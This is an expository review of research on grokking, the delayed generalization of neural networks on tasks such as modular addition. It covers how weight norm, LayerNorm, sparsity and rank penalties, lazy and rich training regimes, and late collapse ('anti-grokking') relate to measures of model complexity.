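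One study trained a one-layer transformer, modelled on the one Varma and colleagues used, on 20% of the addition table modulo 117 for a million steps. In one set of runs the norm could change freely, and in the other the weights were periodically scaled back to their starting norm. The networks with a roughly constant norm generalized quickly and consistently across seeds. Those with a free norm did so only with strong weight decay, and the learning rate affected them more than the decay strength did.

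Lyle and colleagues also triggered grokking at chosen times. They held the norm constant and trained for up to several hundred thousand steps at a learning rate too low for grokking, then raised the rate. The networks generalized when the rate was raised to 0.01 but not to 0.001. The memorized solution had not become harder to leave with time, and the networks needed only larger updates to generalize.

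The clamp results agree with this account that a constant norm does not prevent grokking, but they do not fit the stronger claim that the effective learning rate alone sets the delay. In the clamp study's table, networks at ρ = 1.30 with a learning rate of 0.008 had about five times the effective learning rate of networks at ρ = 0.85 with a learning rate of 0.001, but took 11 times as long to grok. In the temperature experiment, the time to grok changed by a factor of 3.7 even though the learning rate and the norm were both constant.

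The learning rate still matters despite those comparisons. Truong and colleagues describe its effect as about twofold, compared with 19-fold for the norm. At the usual norm, however, raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.008 shortened the time to grok by a factor of 3.2. The norm still had a far larger effect relative to the size of the change, since it varied by a factor of only 1.5.

### What LayerNorm changes

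LayerNorm is a step in many transformers that rescales a list of internal values to a standard size. If every weight before it doubles, its output stays the same. A network with LayerNorm can therefore have a large weight norm without large scores, so the norm should have less influence.

Truong and colleagues measured and clamped weight norms in a one-layer attention model. With LayerNorm, the total norm at grokking varied by 15–17% as they changed the size of the training set. The norm of the output weights varied by only 3–5%. These weights come after the last LayerNorm, so their norm still affects the size of the output scores. Clamping any one group of weights above its usual norm delayed grokking by at most a factor of about two.

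Without LayerNorm, the same kind of model was even more sensitive to the norm than the plain network. Its usual norm was about 37, and it grokked after 718 steps at ρ = 0.85, 6,608 at 1.00 and 73,966 at 1.15. The exponent is ln(73,966 / 718) / 0.30 ≈ 15.4, about twice that of the plain network. At that rate, a 10% higher norm makes grokking take almost five times as long. The contrast with the LayerNorm model supports the view that the norm matters mainly where it controls the size of the scores. In the follow-up, a temperature of 1.7 also shortened the time to grok in a transformer without LayerNorm, from about 16,100 steps to 3,500 at ρ = 1.15.

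Lyle and colleagues found that when they added LayerNorm to their transformer, networks with a constant norm no longer generalized, even at a high effective learning rate. They explain that LayerNorm makes the inputs to the attention layer much larger, so attention concentrates too sharply and becomes hard to train. A network can shrink the weights involved only if its norm is free to change. The constant-norm networks generalized again once the researchers applied weight decay to LayerNorm's scale parameters. In this architecture, those parameters had to shrink, but the total norm of the weight matrices did not.

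### The norm's level and its fall

Liu and colleagues, Lyle and colleagues and the Hanoi group all trained transformers or plain networks that learned modular addition at a constant norm. The general circuit can therefore take over without a fall in the total norm. If the norm measures complexity, as Miller and colleagues propose, then complexity by that measure need not fall either. Other experiments have found grokking with a rising norm.

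The level of the norm still strongly affects when grokking happens. Weight decay can speed up grokking by bringing the norm down to a level where the network learns faster, which would explain why networks under similar decay grok at similar norms. In networks without LayerNorm trained with cross-entropy, the norm appears to affect timing mostly by changing the size of the scores. The detailed evidence for this comes from one small group, since the clamp study, the temperature experiment and the norm-freezing test all share a first author.

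Neither the clamp study nor its follow-up reports compressed size, effective rank or the local learning coefficient. Measuring compressed size while the norm is clamped would help separate the two. At ρ = 1.15, a network memorizes within a few hundred steps and groks around step 13,000, and its norm is constant for almost all of the time between. If its compressed size dropped near step 13,000, shrinking weights could not be the cause. If its compressed size stayed high, the drops that DeMoss and colleagues measured might be due more to weight decay than to the circuit.

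Comparing the compressed sizes of networks with different norms would need more care, because larger scores alone can make a network compress to a smaller file. Before compressing the networks, an experimenter could adjust the temperature so that their scores are the same size.

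## Cases where complexity and generalization come apart

In the clamp experiments, networks learned the general circuit at a constant weight norm. Other researchers have found networks that generalize while their norm rises, and models whose norm falls although they never learn the rule. Some networks store the same circuit at very different sizes. Others generalize and then stop generalizing, with no clear sign of this in most complexity measures. A common reply is that the weight norm is only a proxy for complexity, and that a better measure may still fall when a network generalizes. Testing this requires runs in which a second measure was recorded.

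### Generalization with a rising norm

In an early example from 2023, Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on a polynomial function by plain gradient descent. Miller and colleagues note that it showed a form of grokking without any explicit penalty on complexity. In 2024, Golechha reported grokking without weight decay on more realistic tasks, with a growing weight norm. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) confirmed this on images of handwritten digits.

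Golechha also suggested that a sharp drop in absolute weight entropy, the size-dependent score that Zhou and colleagues later used, signals generalization. Such a drop is hard to interpret when weights are growing, because growth alone can lower the score without making the network simpler. A weight adds most to the score at a size of about 0.37 and adds less as it grows beyond that. For example, a hundred weights score about 35 if each is 0.5, but zero if each is 1.

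*When Data Falls Short* makes the most direct claim of such a case in modular arithmetic. Its one-layer transformers learned addition and subtraction modulo 107 without weight decay while their norm rose throughout training. But each was trained by knowledge distillation from a teacher network that had already grokked the same operation modulo 113. The student's loss combined the usual loss on the correct answer with a penalty for differing from the teacher's output probabilities. Those probabilities can carry far more information than the correct answer alone, so the students were not learning only from the training pairs.

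Without a teacher, the network trained on 30% of the pairs grokked with weight decay but did not generalize within 15,000 steps without it. When trained on 20% of the pairs, neither network generalized within 30,000 steps. With the teacher, networks generalized quickly even on 20%, largely without the delay that defines grokking, and weight decay still improved their final accuracy.

The study is therefore weak evidence about what makes an ordinary network switch from a table to a circuit. It argues that weight decay mainly prevents rounding errors, and it used a loss modified to avoid them. Yet with 30% of the pairs and no teacher, whether the network generalized within 15,000 steps still depended on weight decay.

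The one-faint-feature model of Gning and Dohmatob is a cleaner case because its equations give the norm at every stage. The model multiplies the useful feature, which has strength ε, by two weights, u and v, so the share of the answer that this feature supplies is θ = εuv. If u and v start equal, they stay equal, and u² + v² = 2θ/ε. With n examples and d random features, the weights on the random features have a squared norm of about (1 − θ)² × d/(n − d). Accuracy on new data depends on θ divided by the norm of the weights on the random features.

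The table applies these formulas to one of their settings, with 400 examples, 360 random features, ε = 0.01 and no weight decay.

| θ | Squared norm, random features | Squared norm, u and v | Total | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 102 | 63% |
| 0.83 | 0.3 | 166 | 166 | 95% |
| 1 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 100% |

The total squared norm rises about 22-fold as the model learns the rule, even though the model becomes much simpler by description length. It goes from relying on 360 weights with no pattern to needing only u and v. The norm rises because a faint feature needs large weights.

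### Penalties on sparsity and rank

Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, tested two penalties other than weight decay. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and penalizing it favours sparse solutions, in which most weights are zero. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and penalizing it favours low rank.

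They prove that the two phases known from weight decay, a quick fit and then a slow drift toward a smaller penalty, also occur with other penalties if the starting point satisfies a condition on the training loss. With learning rate α and a small penalty of strength β, the drift takes about

D² / (αβη)

steps, where D is the distance between the weights at memorization and the best solution, and η is the required precision. The model groks if the solution with the smallest penalty is also the one that generalizes.

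In a plain network trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 97, all three penalties produced grokking, and weaker penalties lengthened the delay between memorization and generalization. With only the ℓ1 penalty, the network generalized even though its ordinary weight norm rose after memorization.

For example, suppose a model has two weights and the true rule is "return the second input", so the correct weights are (0, 1). The only training example has inputs (1, 2) and answer 2. Both pairs of weights below fit it exactly.

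| Weights | Weight norm | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.8) | 0.89 | 1.2 |
| (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.0 |

Weight decay favours the first pair, which gives wrong answers on other examples, while an ℓ1 penalty favours the second. A model that moves from the first pair to the second therefore learns the rule as its ℓ2 norm rises and its ℓ1 norm falls.

Notsawo and colleagues ran a larger version with 100 unknown weights, five of them non-zero, and 30 measurements. The training error fell to about one millionth early on, but the model recovered the true weights only much later. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty strength of 0.00001, the penalty moved each weight toward zero by a millionth per step, so removing an unneeded weight of 0.1 would take at least 100,000 steps. They saw the same delay when recovering a 10 × 10 grid of numbers, built from two simple patterns, from 70 visible entries.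 The nuclear norm penalty removed the surplus patterns one after another, starting with the weakest.

### A falling norm without the rule

On the same problems, Notsawo and colleagues used weak weight decay as the only penalty and started the 100 weights at a norm of 10. The model fitted its measurements, but its error relative to the true weights stayed high for a long time and then dropped abruptly, as in grokking. The norm fell too, but the model settled on a wrong answer.

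The measurements constrain only 30 of the 100 directions in weight space. The loss has no effect in the other 70, so the starting weights' components there remain until weight decay removes them. Removing them causes the late drop in error. The model then reaches the fit with the smallest norm, which lacks any part of the true answer that lies in the unconstrained directions. With random measurements, that part accounts for about 70% of the true answer's squared norm on average, and more training with the same penalty cannot recover it.

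The term "grokking without understanding", which Levi and colleagues had used for linear models, has also been applied to a regression problem in which the model suddenly improves on unseen data without finding the rule. This occurred even with far too few measurements to recover the true weights. Regression error can fall substantially and still be large, so this is not a case of a network reaching near-perfect accuracy. It does show that a falling norm can accompany a sudden improvement on unseen data even when the model has not found the rule.

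In this case the weight norm was a misleading measure of complexity, but a count of non-zero weights would not have been. Weight decay shrank the weights without reducing the number of non-zero ones, whereas the true solution has only five. Among these cases, this one best supports the reply that the norm is only a proxy for complexity.

The result also depends on how the model stores its weights. In an experiment by Boursier and colleagues, weight decay did recover the hidden entries of a grid that the model could build from up to ten patterns. When two weights multiply to give θ, the smallest possible sum of their squares is 2|θ|, so weight decay on the two factors acts like an ℓ1 penalty on their product. Consistent with this, Notsawo and colleagues found that splitting each weight into several factors let the model recover sparse solutions, and that with small starting weights it needed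 no penalty.

### One circuit at several sizes

*Grokking vs. Learning* compares trained networks that compute modular addition in the same way but differ in how well they compress. Each network had one hidden layer of ReLU units and was trained on 70% of the pairs for addition modulo 113. The experiments varied only a factor that multiplied the starting weights. With a factor of about 0.4 or less, the networks generalized soon after fitting the training pairs, and with larger factors they grokked.

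To check that both groups had learned the same features, the researchers measured how concentrated each hidden unit's weights were on a few wave components. The score is 1 if one component holds all the strength and 1/2 if a sine and a cosine share it equally, as expected for a unit devoted to one frequency. The average was 0.43 for the networks that grokked and 0.53 for the others.

Compressibility was measured by pruning. In each layer, a growing fraction of the smallest weights was set to zero, and test accuracy was recorded for each fraction. If a is the average accuracy over all fractions from 0 to 1, the compressibility is 1/(1 − a). A network that keeps perfect accuracy until half its weights are gone, and then gets everything wrong, scores 2. If its accuracy stays perfect until 90% are gone, it scores 10.

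The networks that grokked had about the same compressibility whatever their starting factor. Those that didn't grok became more compressible as the factor shrank, but their training loss was higher. Compressibility was not related to test loss or to the local learning coefficient. The effect disappeared when the researchers increased the batch size, the number of examples per training step, from 64 to 200. A network's pruned size therefore depends on details of its training as well as the algorithm it computes, and two complexity measures can rank the same two correct networks differently.

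The study's most dramatic result warrants more caution. With ten times the weight decay and small starting weights, a network lost only 5% of its accuracy after the researchers removed 95% of its weights, which they describe as 25-fold compression. But the concentration score in these networks fell almost tenfold, so they no longer had the same clean features. They were also close to the point where training fails, since networks with 30% more weight decay did not learn the task.

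In the networks that grokked, compressibility peaked just after the jump to generalization, at 67% above its final value, then declined while the hidden units kept concentrating on single frequencies. Pruning may be a poor measure of this change because a clean wave can still need a non-zero weight for every number from 0 to 112. A method that detects low rank can describe the same wave compactly, so compressed size could fall while the network becomes harder to prune.

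In a second task in the study, the weight norm fell without a matching change in the circuit. A convolutional network, a type commonly used for images, classified 16 × 16 snapshots of a simulated magnet as ordered or disordered, using 300 training snapshots. It eventually used the snapshot's energy, which depends on how many neighbouring sites disagree. But for most of the long delay before generalization, the weights moved almost straight toward zero while the units' correlation with energy hardly changed.

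### Generalization lost after grokking

Prakash and Martin kept training networks long after grokking and found that generalization can disappear. Their main example is a three-layer network with 200 units in each hidden layer. It learned to classify handwritten digits from 1,000 images, starting from weights eight times their normal size, without weight decay. Test accuracy rose after about 100,000 steps and peaked at about a million. By ten million steps it had fallen sharply, while training accuracy remained perfect. They call this late collapse "anti-grokking".

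Unlike ungrokking, the collapse happened with an unchanged training set. The circuit-efficiency account doesn't predict it, since the network had no weight decay. Prakash and Martin describe the collapse as a return to chance, but their plotted curve for this network ends near 50%, while guessing among ten digits would give 10%. With weight decay of 0.01, the drop was slight.

They also trained a small transformer on modular addition for much longer than usual and report the same collapse. The transformer is more relevant to how a memorized table gives way to a general circuit. The digit network resembles the setup in *Omnigrok*, which found that oversized starting weights damaged the network's representation early in training.

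In the digit network, three measures gave no clear warning of the collapse in test accuracy: the weight norm, absolute weight entropy, and an estimate of how much the scores change when 10% of the weights become zero. If complexity tracked generalization in both directions, it should rise again during the collapse. Activation sparsity, the share of units that are nearly inactive, rose both before test accuracy peaked and during the collapse, so a given value doesn't show whether the network is about to generalize or has stopped generalizing.

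Prakash and Martin propose a different signal, which they call correlation traps. They shuffle the entries of a weight matrix, which destroys any arrangement but keeps the values. They then multiply the shuffled matrix by its transpose and look for eigenvalues far larger than a random matrix would produce. These outliers point to unusual values among the weights, such as a large shift in their average. Without weight decay, the first layer had no traps when the network had only memorized or at peak accuracy, but an average of 7.5 after the collapse.

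The number of traps is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't fully measure complexity, since it was zero both before and after the network learned to generalize. Traps also appeared in the networks with weight decay, which hardly collapsed. The second signal, an exponent that describes how the eigenvalues tail off, was 4.0 after memorization, 2.9 at peak accuracy and 1.1 after the collapse. It kept falling while generalization improved and then got worse. The theory behind the exponent puts the best value at 2, so the average at the peak doesn't match it closely.

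### Lazy and rich regimes

The main rival explanation of grokking concerns how a network learns and makes no claim about its complexity. A training step on one example also changes the network's output on others. The size of that effect depends on the two inputs, x and x′:

K(x, x′) = (gradient of the output at x) · (gradient of the output at x′).

This function, the neural tangent kernel, measures the similarity between inputs. In the lazy regime, the weights move so little that K stays nearly fixed, and the network behaves like the kernel predictor described earlier. In the rich regime, K changes because the network learns new features, such as waves of a particular frequency.

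Kumar and colleagues proposed that a network groks when it first fits its training set in the lazy regime and then moves into the rich one. Chou and colleagues explain that, in this account, the delay depends on a factor that multiplies the network's output and on how well the initial kernel suits the correct answers. Multiplying the output by 10 lets the weights produce the same change in output by moving a tenth as far, so the network can memorize its training set before its features have changed much.

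The proof by Mohamadi and colleagues that a kernel predictor must train on a fixed share of the whole addition table relies on a symmetry. A typical network starts with no information about the order of the numbers, so its initial kernel treats them all alike, and renaming the numbers only renames the predictions. A kernel method with this symmetry must therefore do equally well on ordinary addition and on every scrambled version of it. But after training on n examples, it can only combine n fixed functions, one for each example. These are too few to handle all the scrambled tables unless n grows in proportion to the number of pairs.

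The same study proves that, outside the lazy regime, a two-layer network with squared units can generalize from about p^(5/3) pairs, ignoring constants and logarithms, if it separates the training answers well relative to its largest weight. That is a fraction p^(−1/3) of the table, or roughly 21% for p = 113, 14% for p = 401 and 5% for p = 10,007. Because the constants are ignored, these percentages show only how the requirement shrinks as p grows, and the comparison doesn't establish what a kernel could do with 30% of the table at a single prime.

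On this account, complexity could fall as a by-product of feature learning. Once the hidden units have specialized in a few frequencies, the weight matrices need fewer patterns, so their rank and compressed size would both fall.

The two accounts are hard to separate in many experiments. Multiplying the starting weights by a large factor raises the norm and makes the network lazier. Chou and colleagues point out that this is mathematically equivalent to scaling the output in Kumar's account. Mohamadi and colleagues found that smaller starting weights shrink or remove the delay on modular addition, which both accounts predict. Analysis of the rich regime also relies on assumptions about complexity. Mohamadi and colleagues add a weak penalty on the largest weight to move the network out of the lazy regime, and their guarantee applies only to networks where that weight is small.

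### Delayed generalization outside neural networks

A linear model, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, has a fixed kernel. It can't move from lazy to rich learning, so any delay in its generalization must have another cause. Miller and colleagues produced such a delay in a linear model with four inputs, one useful and three misleading. Trained on two examples with weight decay in its loss, the model reached high accuracy on them early but did much worse on validation data between about epochs 20 and 1,000. By epoch 2,000, training and validation accuracy were close, though validation accuracy didn't reach 100% in every run.

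The researchers had to choose unusual starting weights, 0.0005 for the useful input and 0.9 for each of the three misleading inputs. The penalty is the sum of the squared weights divided by 0.5, so it starts at about 3 × 0.81 / 0.5 = 4.9, nearly all from the misleading inputs. They note that a penalty of this form is equivalent to description length when the assumed spread of each weight is fixed. The model did not grok without weight decay.

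Miller and colleagues also found grokking in Gaussian processes, which predict from the similarity between inputs and adjust how quickly that similarity fades with distance. One task asked for the parity of three relevant inputs hidden among 37 random ones. Training balanced the fit to the data against a complexity term, and grokking again disappeared when they removed that term. Complexity and generalization remain linked in these experiments, which show that grokking can occur without neural networks and, in the linear case, without feature learning. Miller and colleagues suggest that grokking may be possible in any model whose training weighs error against complexity, but they do not claim that grokking always requires this mechanism.

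Mallinar and colleagues extended the result to modular arithmetic with recursive feature machines, which are also not neural networks. Each machine fits a kernel predictor, uses the predictor's gradients to revise the similarity measure, and repeats. The kernel lower bound doesn't apply, because it covers only kernels chosen before the method sees the data. Gning and Dohmatob report that generalization in these machines is associated with the appearance of block-circulant structure, in which each row of a block repeats the row above, shifted by one place. A 113 × 113 block of this kind takes 113 numbers to describe instead of 12,769. This suggests that description length falls alongside feature learning, even in a model with no layers of weights to decay.

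### The proxy reply

The weight norm can rise while complexity, as measured by the largest weight, falls. Suppose that one of a hundred weights is 1 and the rest are 0. If they all change to 0.5, the weight norm rises from 1 to 5 and the largest weight falls from 1 to 0.5. Mohamadi and colleagues cite evidence that Adam, the optimizer in many of these experiments, tends to favour solutions with a small largest weight. Training with Adam may therefore limit complexity somewhat even without weight decay.

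The table shows what the studies that followed the norm recorded besides it.

| Case | Weight norm | Second measure | What the second measure did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with a grokked teacher (*When Data Falls Short*) | Rose | None | |
| Golechha's networks | Rose | Absolute weight entropy | Fell sharply, which growing weights can cause |
| Addition with an ℓ1 penalty (Notsawo and colleagues) | Rose | ℓ1 norm | Ends near its minimum, according to their theorem |
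| Sparse problem with weight decay only (Notsawo and colleagues) | Fell | Number of non-zero weights | Did not fall, and the model did not learn the rule |
| Digits after ten million steps (Prakash and Martin) | No clear signal of the collapse | Three other measures | No clear signal of the collapse |

In the ℓ1 experiment, training penalized the second measure directly, so its fall is no more informative than a falling norm under weight decay. Only in the problem trained with only weight decay did a second measure contradict the norm and prove correct. For the student networks with a teacher, the reply remains possible, but no evidence supports it.

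The claim that complexity falls during grokking becomes untestable if its defenders can always appeal to a measure that nobody has taken. Kolmogorov complexity makes this easy, because when a compressor shows no fall, they can say it missed the pattern. Choosing the measure after seeing the run is almost as bad, because measures differ in which layer they examine, how much loss they tolerate and whether they detect rank. With enough combinations, one is likely to fall near the jump in test accuracy.

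A complexity measure can also be so close to the definition of success that it is guaranteed to fall when the model succeeds. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, one could define complexity as the norm of the weights on the random features. After early training, that norm is proportional to 1 − θ, so it falls exactly as the model learns the useful feature. With this definition, complexity would track generalization perfectly, and no experiment with that model could show otherwise.

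The reply is a scientific claim only if the measure, its settings, and the results that would count against it are specified before the run. For *When Data Falls Short*, one could fix the loss tolerance in advance and compute the compressed size of saved copies of the student networks and of the networks without a teacher that memorized and never generalized. If the reply is right, compressed size should fall in the students while their norm rises, and stay high in those without a teacher. Anti-grokking is a harder test because the same measure would have to fall when the network starts to generalize and rise again when it stops.
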